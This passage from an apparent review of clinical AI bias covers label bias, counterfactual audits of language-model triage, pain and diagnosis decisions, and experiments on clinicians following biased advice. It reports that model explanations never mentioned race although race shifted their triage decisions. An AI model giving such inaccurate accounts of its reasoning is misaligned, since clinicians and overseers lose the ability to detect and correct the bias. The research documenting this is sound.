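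### When more information makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every available piece of information, on the assumption that it will ignore whatever doesn't help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that this can backfire when the label is biased. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the information the model already has, and Z an extra feature. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out makes predictions of Y at least as accurate whenever

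sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The "| X" restricts the comparison to patients who are alike on X. So an extra feature does harm if, among these patients, it is positively associated with the recorded outcome but negatively associated with the true one, or the reverse.

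One example is about crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the risk score of the person who is less likely to reoffend.

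Suppose two patients each have three recorded conditions, but doctors have found about 90% of the first patient's conditions and 60% of the second's. The first patient then has roughly 3.3 conditions in total and the second has five. The first patient may still receive more new diagnoses next year, because more frequent appointments let doctors find more of the conditions that develop. A model trained to predict diagnoses could then use the number of appointments to rank the healthier patient as higher risk.

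Extra information is still useful if errors in the label are random and unrelated to the features, but it is difficult to tell whether they are. A developer can calculate the covariance of Z with the recorded outcome. Calculating its covariance with the true outcome requires either better data or an assumption about how the record was produced.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial version of the original patient data that Obermeyer's team had published. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 128 measures of current health, and the other added past costs and demographic details, for 150 inputs in total. However many places the care programme had, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients. A hospital that can't replace a biased label may therefore do better by giving the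 model less information.

The same problem could affect language models that read whole notes. A note includes symptoms and test results, but it can also reveal the patient's insurance, how often they see a doctor, and whether the clinician believed them. These details may predict the care a patient receives better than the care the patient needs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did not test language models, but a more general version of their result does not require a linear model. Suppose a model that uses these extra details scores some patients higher than others with the same medical findings. If the higher-scoring patients are not sicker on average, the extra details do not make the model more accurate about illness.

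Stigmatizing language could be one of those details. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), language models made progressively worse treatment decisions as the number of stigmatizing sentences in a note rose from zero to seven. Sentences expressing doubt about the patient's symptoms worsened decisions the most. If clinicians who read such notes also undertreat the patient, fine-tuning on their decisions would reward the model for undertreating patients whose notes contain this language.

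Removing a clinician's disbelief from a note is harder than dropping a column from a table. A developer could first extract the symptoms and test results and give the final model only those. That would discard some medical context, and the extraction could introduce its own errors.

### Better labels and what they cost

The most direct fix is to measure the outcome more accurately, as the diabetes survey did with a blood test. In the worked example, the hospital could test 500 random patients from each group. This would estimate the true rate in each group to within about 3.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 12% from 20%, and the hospital could then recalibrate the model to the results. But it would have to pay for 1,000 tests, mostly on people who don't have the disease, and the sample could be biased if many patients in one group declined. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that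 even a sample too small for training can show which features make predictions of the true outcome worse.

For outcomes without a simple test, experts can review the labels. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist review 1,200 radiology reports that a program had labelled "No Finding". The radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the age group for which image models trained on these labels also performed worst. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity.

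A better language model could extract more accurate labels from the reports, but it could not identify a finding that the original radiologist had missed. The reviewer could not identify it either, having seen only the reports and not the X-rays. Finding those errors would require a second reading of the images, which takes more of a specialist's time.

Comparing existing labels takes less work than collecting new ones. Zhang and colleagues also compared the image model's predictions with in-hospital deaths and lengths of stay. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a clear X-ray, older patients were more likely to have a long stay. The researchers could not tell whether this came from errors in the X-ray labels or from normal differences in how hospitals care for older people. Disagreement between labels can reveal a problem, but someone with medical knowledge still has to decide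 which label is closer to the truth.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues offer a statistical correction for diseases that get steadily worse. If doctors usually find a disease late in one group, they have probably been missing early cases in that group. The method works as follows:

1. A statistical model estimates each patient's unseen disease stage over time (none, early or late) from the dates and results of their tests.
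2. It also estimates how often doctors test each group at each stage.
3. It calculates how likely each undiagnosed patient in the less-tested group would have been to get a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as the other group.
4. It changes some of the "no disease" labels accordingly, and the developer trains the prediction model on the corrected labels.

In simulated data, where the true answer was known, the ordinary model predicted too few cases in the underdiagnosed group. The correction changed the ratio of actual to predicted cases from 1.34 to 1.02. The researchers also tested the method on kidney disease in UK health records. Doctors were far more likely to order a urine test for patients with diabetes, so they could miss kidney disease in patients without diabetes. For those patients, the correction changed the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. Nobody knows how many of them had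 undiagnosed disease, so the second result depends on the method's assumptions.

The method relies on doctors finding late-stage disease equally often in both groups. If they also overlook severe illness more often in one group, the correction will probably be too small. The method also needs dated test results, which many records lack. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues did not use a language model, but a developer could fine-tune one on labels corrected this way.

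A hospital that can't obtain better labels can still calculate how wrong the existing ones would have to be to change its conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict reoffending. One tool seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders in Pennsylvania. That apparent error could disappear if police had failed to arrest just 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended, assuming they had caught all the Black offenders who did. In the worked example, the model's apparent error for group B would disappear if doctors had missed 40% of the group's cases. This analysis takes little work, but clinicians still have to judge whether 40% is plausible.

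Biased labels can also make a performance gap look larger than it is. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) measured how accurately a model outlined structures in medical images. The model performed worse for younger patients than for older ones, by 0.056 with the original labels and still by 0.040 with more accurate ones. The original labels had therefore overstated the gap by 40%.

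Counterfactual tests like the one Aljohani and colleagues ran can't detect biased labels. An audit for label bias needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the decisions the model learned from.

Hospitals that buy a model may not know which outcome it learned to predict. Runquist recommends that they demand transparency from vendors, and offers a checklist for equity audits before purchase, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. These hospitals may be the least able to pay for extra tests or expert reviews, and their patients' illnesses may be the most often missing from the record.

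## Measured effects on triage, pain treatment and diagnosis

A hospital can test a model's recommendations even if it can't find out which labels the model learned from. Researchers usually do this with counterfactual tests. Zack and colleagues (2024) ran an early one on GPT-4 and found racial and gender bias in its diagnoses and care plans. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that when Zack's team asked GPT-4 to invent patients, it made too many of them men, even for diseases such as COVID-19 that affect both sexes about equally.

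*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports more than 1.7 million answers from nine models, each given 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions. The models recommended more urgent or more invasive care for marginalized patients. This is surprising if models simply copy their training records, because clinicians have tended to undertreat Black patients' pain and to undertriage Black patients more often. Later audits have found shifts in both directions, and some have found almost none.

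### Race and urgency

Some developers now combine several models into a team, on the assumption that discussion averages out individual errors. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also averages out bias. They added one word for race to 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, so that a 47-year-old man became a 47-year-old Black or white man. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first chose a triage level independently, then saw some or all of the others' answers and could revise their own twice. A final step combined the answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models with four ways of sharing answers, which made 20 teams, and ran each team three times.

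The Black version's average triage level was more urgent in 57 of the 60 runs, and the other three runs showed no difference. Individual cases went both ways. One team of Qwen3 models rated the Black version more urgent in 23 of 360 comparisons and the white version more urgent in six, a net difference of 17, or 0.047 triage levels per comparison. Across the 20 teams, the average gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 levels.

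All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they aren't independent confirmations. The effect had the same direction in five different model families, which is more convincing. It also extended beyond Black patients. Hispanic patients got more urgent levels than white patients in 19 of the 20 teams, and Asian patients did in 18.

When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to ignore demographics at the final step, or removed race from the text that step read, the gap changed by no more than about 0.02 levels. By then the earlier answers already contained the difference. Asking every member of the team to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. The gap disappeared when no member saw the patient's race, as it must in a test that changes only that word, but real notes also contain proxies for race. In a rerun that asked for reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing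 decisions mentioned race, so the explanations gave no warning of the bias.

### Sex and age

Women can fare much worse than men with the same symptoms. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three models, 30 times for each combination of age and sex. The table shows how often the models referred young patients to an emergency room.

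| Model | Women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age) and to recommend an ordinary appointment. For men, they kept a tumour or other mass as a possible cause. The difference disappeared when the patient was 65.

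A model can reasonably consider this condition more likely in a young woman. But young women also get brain tumours, and the models rated the symptoms about equally severe in both sexes (7 to 9 out of 10). The gaps are very large, but they come from a single set of symptoms, so we can't tell how often similar gaps occur with other complaints.

Unaltered notes from real patients can reveal a bias. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* describes a model that had to pick the more urgent of two children from their notes. The model was right nearly 90% of the time when an infant was more urgent than an adolescent, but only half of the time when the adolescent was more urgent. It seems to have treated youth itself as a sign of urgency, which led it to underrate sicker teenagers.

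*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined sex and race together and found gaps between the combined groups. Checking one characteristic at a time can miss such gaps.

### Details that move sick patients down the queue

In October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that, unlike most counterfactual tests, used patients' later outcomes to determine which answer was right. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design. The researchers took emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open models which patient to prioritise. Given only neutral clinical information, the models performed well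 above chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model away from the right choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor detail caused some harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning homelessness or substance use also caused harmful changes, but race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

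Stigmatizing wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the paired phrases didn't always state the same facts. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These are different medical situations, so part of the gap may come from the facts rather than the tone.

*Artificial Intolerance* isolated the effect of wording better, because it changed only the number of stigmatizing sentences. Even one such sentence could shift the models' decisions toward less aggressive treatment. A note can also disadvantage a patient without stigmatizing language or any mention of race. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 indirect details about patients, each in a positive and a negative form, and reported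 that hidden biases persist.

The result for race may be compatible with *Disparity Laundering*, although the two seem to contradict each other. Jarrett's team added the detail to the description of the patient who was at higher risk. If the word "Black" made a model treat that patient as more urgent, it would have helped the model choose correctly, and the test would not have counted this as harm.

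### Pain treatment

Current models show little sign of the racial disparity found in pain care by human clinicians, at least in short, tidy cases. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, such as with reasoning on or off. They used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a clinician-written set for testing bias. They varied the patient in each case across four races and both sexes. Some versions stated race and sex, and others gave only a name (with pronouns in the Q-Pain cases).

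The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10. In the Q-Pain cases, they also chose whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. The table shows results for six of the models on these cases when the patient's race and sex were stated.

| Model | Offered an opioid to a white man | Gave him the high dose | Largest difference in offers to another group (percentage points) |
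|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% | −2.0 (white women) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% | +2.0 (white women) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | +1.3 (Black men) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 34% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% | +10.3 (Black men) |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 36% | −0.7 (Asian women) |

With so many comparisons, some large differences will appear by chance. After correcting for this across all 1,386 comparisons in the larger part of the study, Young and Matthews found no significant difference. Under a looser correction within each model, six differences remained, including DeepSeek's, and in all six the models gave Black patients higher pain ratings or more opioids than white men. Young and Matthews also found that any differences in pain ratings were small. In the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were reliably within a quarter of a point.

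The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first part of the study had only six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The Q-Pain cases reduced this uncertainty, but Llama 3.3 70B offered opioids to every white man, so it could not have offered them more often to any other group. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male patient got the high dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's.

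In a trial run, the models mostly repeated the patient's own pain score when a case included it. Two did so every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. An audit built on those cases would have found no bias because the models weren't assessing pain. Young and Matthews therefore removed the scores and described the patients' behaviour instead.

Older models did worse. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender on the Q-Pain cases, and Liu and colleagues found that three Chinese models recommended pain medication more often for men. Newer models may have improved, but the studies also used different prompts. Young and Matthews required short answers in a fixed format, and a long hospital note might still reveal a bias that their cases did not.

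### Diagnosis and the patient's own words

Changing a patient's description can affect diagnosis without consistently favouring one group. Liu and colleagues gave the three Chinese models 19 cases and asked them to rank the ten most likely diagnoses. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran each version 25 times. The rank of the experts' preferred diagnosis changed significantly in 11 cases. Sex affected eight of them, ethnicity seven, income five, education three and insurance two. The models tended to rank the right diagnosis higher for insured patients but otherwise favoured no group consistently, so an average over all the cases could hide most of these changes.

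Patients also describe illness differently from doctors, which may matter more for public chatbots than a patient's stated race does. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three ways. One version sounded like a clinician. In the other two, the patient told the story, once through money and work problems and once through family, tradition and bodily metaphors. An automated check confirmed that each version kept the original facts, and three physicians found no lost facts in the 100 cases they reviewed.

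All 12 models tested did best on the clinician's version, with an average accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 54.6% on the second version and 53.1% on the third. One patient with a form of dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." The clinician's version used the phrase "no hallucinations", and eight of 11 models made the right diagnosis. Given the patient's own words, eight of 11 incorrectly chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

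The three versions differed in more than voice. The patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, often added medical details such as a home remedy, and were generated with a setting that makes a model's writing more varied. Singh and colleagues found that the gap was about the same for shorter and longer accounts and didn't grow with the amount of added detail. In 84 cases, the retelling included the complete original text, yet accuracy was still 6.8 percentage points lower than on the clinician's version, so missing facts are an unlikely explanation. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they can't attribute the whole gap to the patient's voice.

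Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap, mainly by making answers to the clinical version worse. Having the model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary worked better. In the 11 models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy on the patients' accounts rose by 3.9 points. But the models sometimes invented plausible details while rewriting, which in real care could add a symptom the patient never had.

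### How much of a change is random

A language model can give different answers to the same question about the same patient because it usually picks its words partly at random. An audit that counts every changed answer as bias will therefore overstate the bias.

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sentence stating the patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions and compared six models' answers with those to the original questions. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%), including any changes that would have happened on a rerun. Some added sentences made no medical sense, because the program gave the patient's age as 45 whenever it found no age at the start of the question, even if the patient was a newborn.

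Purkayastha and colleagues also asked each model to make a small medical change to a case so that a different answer became correct. Only 25.3% of the attempts succeeded. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed only the patient's sex, from male to female, in a case of bowel disease, and its own answer stayed the same. This test shows how poorly the models identified the facts that decide a case, but not how often irrelevant edits change their answers.

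Repeating the identical prompt provides a better baseline. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed their decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats. A model that changes 20% of its answers when the patient's race changes could therefore be seriously biased or not biased at all, depending on how often its answers change when the same prompt is repeated. In the pain audit, Ministral's answer about strong opioids changed in 17.1% of repeats and in 18.8% of comparisons that also changed the patient's identity, so almost all of its apparent sensitivity to identity was random variation.

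Random changes should raise urgency about as often as they lower it, so a consistent direction is better evidence of bias than a high rate of change. Before any discussion, the Qwen3 models in *Disparity Laundering* rated the Black version more urgent in 80 of 1,440 comparisons and the white version more urgent in 25. If race never made the white version more urgent, those 25 changes would be random, and so would about 25 of the 80. Race would then account for the remaining 55, or 3.8% of comparisons, about half the raw rate of 7.3%.

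### Why the audits disagree

Researchers also signal a patient's group in different ways. In the pain audit, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients' when the case stated race, but only 12 did when a name implied it, and the typical difference was even smaller. A name also suggests age, class and region. The model Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than white men's, mostly because its ratings were unusually low for Greg Baker, one of the two white male names. If Todd Walsh had been the only white male name, the difference would have almost disappeared.

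Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which whether a model was asked to rate people or rank them affected the results about as much as the people's names did. Wang's teams rated one patient at a time, while Jarrett's models chose between two, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers from both.

Differences between the cases probably explain some of the disagreement. Most doctors would consider a broken thigh bone very painful whoever the patient is, but a headache with blurred vision has several possible causes, some of them more common in one sex. In the occupation tests by Sivakumar and colleagues, most of the bias was also in sentences that allowed more than one answer. An audit that uses only clear cases may therefore miss bias that appears in ambiguous ones.

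The same model can behave differently in two hospitals if they run it differently. Young and Matthews ran a compressed version of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and a more precise version through an online service. When race and sex were stated, the online copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often than the local copy. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. Neither copy showed a clear racial difference, but a hospital that audited one copy and used the other would have badly misjudged the doses it would recommend.

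### When a different answer does harm

Missing an emergency is usually worse than sending a healthy person to hospital, but how much worse is a value judgment. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates this judgment from the medical one. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and k the number of times worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. Referring the patient is the better choice when

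p × k > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (k + 1).

With k = 9, the model should refer everyone whose risk is above 10%. With k = 4, the threshold is 20%, so a patient with a 15% risk should not be referred. The researchers asked a model for the risk in one query and for its recommendation in another, then worked out which k best fitted its decisions.

The same method could show why a model refers fewer women to hospital. The model might estimate a lower risk for women, which the medical facts could justify. It might instead estimate the same risk for women and men but use a higher risk threshold for referring women, and that would have no medical justification.

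Overtriage can delay care for other patients because emergency staff can see only so many people at once. If a model moves one patient forward because of race, someone else waits longer. Wang and colleagues add that unnecessary tests and admissions can injure patients and cost money. They reject the idea that more urgent care for Black patients is a benefit, because the urgency is based on race rather than need.

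The shift might partly make up for human undertriage, but Sax and colleagues found that Black patients in California had more overtriage as well as more undertriage. A model that raises urgency whenever a note contains the word "Black" would correct some of the undertriage and add to the overtriage. It would also do nothing for a patient whose note doesn't state race.

When a model's answers differ by race, the answer for the white patient may be the wrong one. In 60 cases with a recorded triage level, Wang's models tended to choose less urgent levels than the nurses had. In four of the five models, the more urgent answers for Black patients were therefore slightly closer to the nurses' decisions. Lowering the urgency of those answers to match the answers for white patients would have removed the gap but increased undertriage.

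*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026), a review, projects that AI-assisted triage overall would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. If the two low figures go together, and the two high ones, that is three or four unnecessary escalations for each additional emergency caught, which most people would probably accept. It would be less acceptable if one group of patients got most of the extra alarms and another had most of the remaining missed emergencies. The review's equity figures are also projections, so we can't use them to determine whether this happens.

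More pain treatment or more referrals can sometimes mean worse care. Too little pain relief leaves a patient suffering, but too high an opioid dose can cause dependence or dangerously slow breathing. Liu's models referred patients from ethnic minorities, poor patients and uninsured patients to other hospitals more often. These referrals could give patients access to a specialist, but Liu and colleagues interpret them as a possible refusal to treat. An audit that scored every referral as extra care would count the higher referral rate as an advantage for these patients.

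### Tracing an effect to a training stage

An audit of a finished model rarely shows which stage of training caused a bias. The higher urgency assigned to Black patients, for example, could come from medical text that links Black patients with severe illness, or from preference training that rewards extra care when a question mentions race. Either cause would produce the same answers from the finished model. Young and Matthews suggest the second for their own results, and it would fit the weaker effect of names, but they did not test it.

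To separate them, researchers would need to run the same cases on versions of one model saved before and after each stage. Yahia and colleagues did this for general stereotypes in small open models, but most commercial developers don't release such versions. A bias can also arise after training. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 in teams that exchanged answers through one central member, and the models began to order more scans for men only after the discussion started. This finding came from only ten cases, and the tendency had disappeared by the final decision.

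A hospital can at least measure the effects of its own changes by keeping the earlier version and running the same cases on both. Aljohani and colleagues could attribute the steadier triage answers to fine-tuning because they also tested the original model. The same comparison works for a new prompt or a team of models.

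## How clinicians act on biased advice

In a hospital, a nurse or doctor usually reads a model's recommendation before it affects the patient's care. A biased recommendation does harm only if that person follows it or fails to notice what it missed. Researchers have tested how often this happens by giving clinicians deliberately biased or wrong advice.

### An instruction or a warning flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white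 or African American, and whether the summary described him as Muslim or didn't mention religion.

Most participants also saw advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model. The researchers made the biased model by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early model, to suggest calling the police much more often for African American and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short example sentences. The advice either told participants what to do ("you should call for police help") or only flagged the call for a risk of violence.

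The table shows the odds of calling the police for an African American man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to one whose religion was not mentioned. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Clinicians, African American | Clinicians, Muslim | Lay people, African American | Lay people, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
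| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the biased instructions produced significant differences. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, odds 1.54 times as high would mean calling the police for about 40% of African American men. The effects on clinicians and lay people were similar, so clinical experience gave no clear protection.

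Clinicians followed biased instructions about as readily as unbiased ones. An instruction to call the police multiplied their odds of calling by 2.82 when it came from the biased model and 2.74 when it came from the unbiased one. Flags from the biased model had no significant effect, while flags from the unbiased model multiplied the odds by 1.57. Using flags instead of instructions therefore protected clinicians from biased advice but also seemed to weaken the influence of unbiased advice.

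Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because there were unreasonably many of them. If so, a model with a subtler bias might still mislead people. The estimate for clinicians who saw biased flags is also imprecise: the odds for African American men could plausibly have been from 0.76 to 1.65 times those for white men, so flags may not remove the whole effect. And because the summaries stated race openly, participants may have been more careful than they would be if they had to infer it from a name or a voice.

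### Explanations and training

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians catch a biased answer when the model shows how it reached it. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

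Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the areas on the chest X-ray that influenced the prediction. These heatmaps could highlight plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
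| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that participants also chose the correct treatment less often with the biased predictions (55.1% of the time) than without AI (70.3%). Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient characteristics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

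The study tested image models and did not measure a gap in care between patient groups. A language model's written reasoning may leave out race even when race changed the answer. A clinician would then have no visible clue comparable to the highlighted bones.

Training clinicians to question AI doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an adjusted 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The errors were unrelated to patients' race or sex,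 but a clinician who misses a plain medical error will probably also miss a biased recommendation that looks medically reasonable.

### How much weight advice gets

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. It can lead a clinician to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the computer didn't flag it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure of how far advice moves a numerical judgment:

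w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. In one study they cite, general practitioners who estimated cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of about 0.54.

Suppose a doctor would estimate a 40% risk for both a man and a woman, but the model gives 40% for the man and 30% for the woman. With a weight of 0.5, the doctor's final estimates are 40% and 35%. If the doctor gives the advice the same weight for every patient, then

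final gap = (1 − w) × doctor's own gap + w × model's gap.

An unbiased model should therefore reduce a doctor's existing bias, and a biased model can create a gap where the doctor had none.

Time pressure can make clinicians give more weight to an AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct initial judgment after receiving wrong advice. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the experts' reliance on the AI. Other studies have found less reliance under time pressure, so the effect may depend on the task. More time alone wouldn't solve the problem, since the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases.

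### Good advice that leaves a gap

Care can still be unequal when the advice is the same for every patient. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half of the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, then could revise their answers with help from GPT-4.

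After physicians received GPT-4's advice, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white male patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black female patient. The gap barely changed, from 16 points to 15. Goh and colleagues conclude that AI improved decisions without adding bias. That holds for this case, but the study did not test biased advice. For two questions, all physicians read the same prepared response, and for the other two they questioned GPT-4 themselves. When the researchers repeated their prompts with different patient descriptions, GPT-4's suggestions did not vary by race or sex.

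The initial gap is also puzzling. An earlier study with the same case found bias in physicians' answers, and pooling clinicians' judgments reduced it. In the new study, physicians did better for the Black woman, possibly because a researcher was watching them. The new study had only one case and 25 physicians per group, so we can't generalise from either the gap or its persistence.

A much larger experiment found that an image model about equally accurate for light and dark skin could widen a gap in doctors' accuracy between the two. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, then saw the model's suggestions. For the eight main diseases, the share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and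 from 13% to 22% among primary care doctors.

Without the model's help, primary care doctors and dermatologists were both less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With its suggestions, the gap grew by five percentage points among primary care doctors but did not grow significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care doctors knew too little about how these diseases look on dark skin to judge which suggestions to rule out. If so, they could not use the advice equally well for every patient, although the simple formula assumes they can. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this problem.

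### Why the bias is hard to notice

A clinician normally sees one recommendation for one patient and has no second version of the case for comparison. If a model rates a woman's chest pain as level 3, the clinician can't see that it would have rated the same pain in a man as level 2.

Clinicians wouldn't quickly notice the pattern from experience either. Suppose a model misses 10% of emergencies in women and 5% in men. A standard statistical test would need about 430 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Clinicians would also have to learn what happened to each patient after the visit.

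Doctors may not learn that an AI is wrong even when they see every outcome. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels meant nothing, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

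The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, which seems to confirm the labels. The physicians could have spotted the error by comparing only treated patients across the two groups, but they rated the drug as more effective in the "highly sensitive" group (69.5 out of 100, compared with 51).

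In a second experiment, the drug did nothing and 70% of all patients recovered anyway. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and again rated it as more effective in the group the AI had favoured. The task was artificial, because physicians had no patient history or other medical information to check the labels against. But the experiment shows how following a false label can produce results that appear to support that label.

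### When the model repeats the clinician's own view

A clinician may also mistake a model's agreement for independent confirmation when the model is only repeating what the clinician told it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's input affects a model's advice. They used 61 difficult published cases and eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 21 configurations. Each model first analysed a case alone, then analysed it again after reading a simulated clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, with instructions to still do its own analysis.

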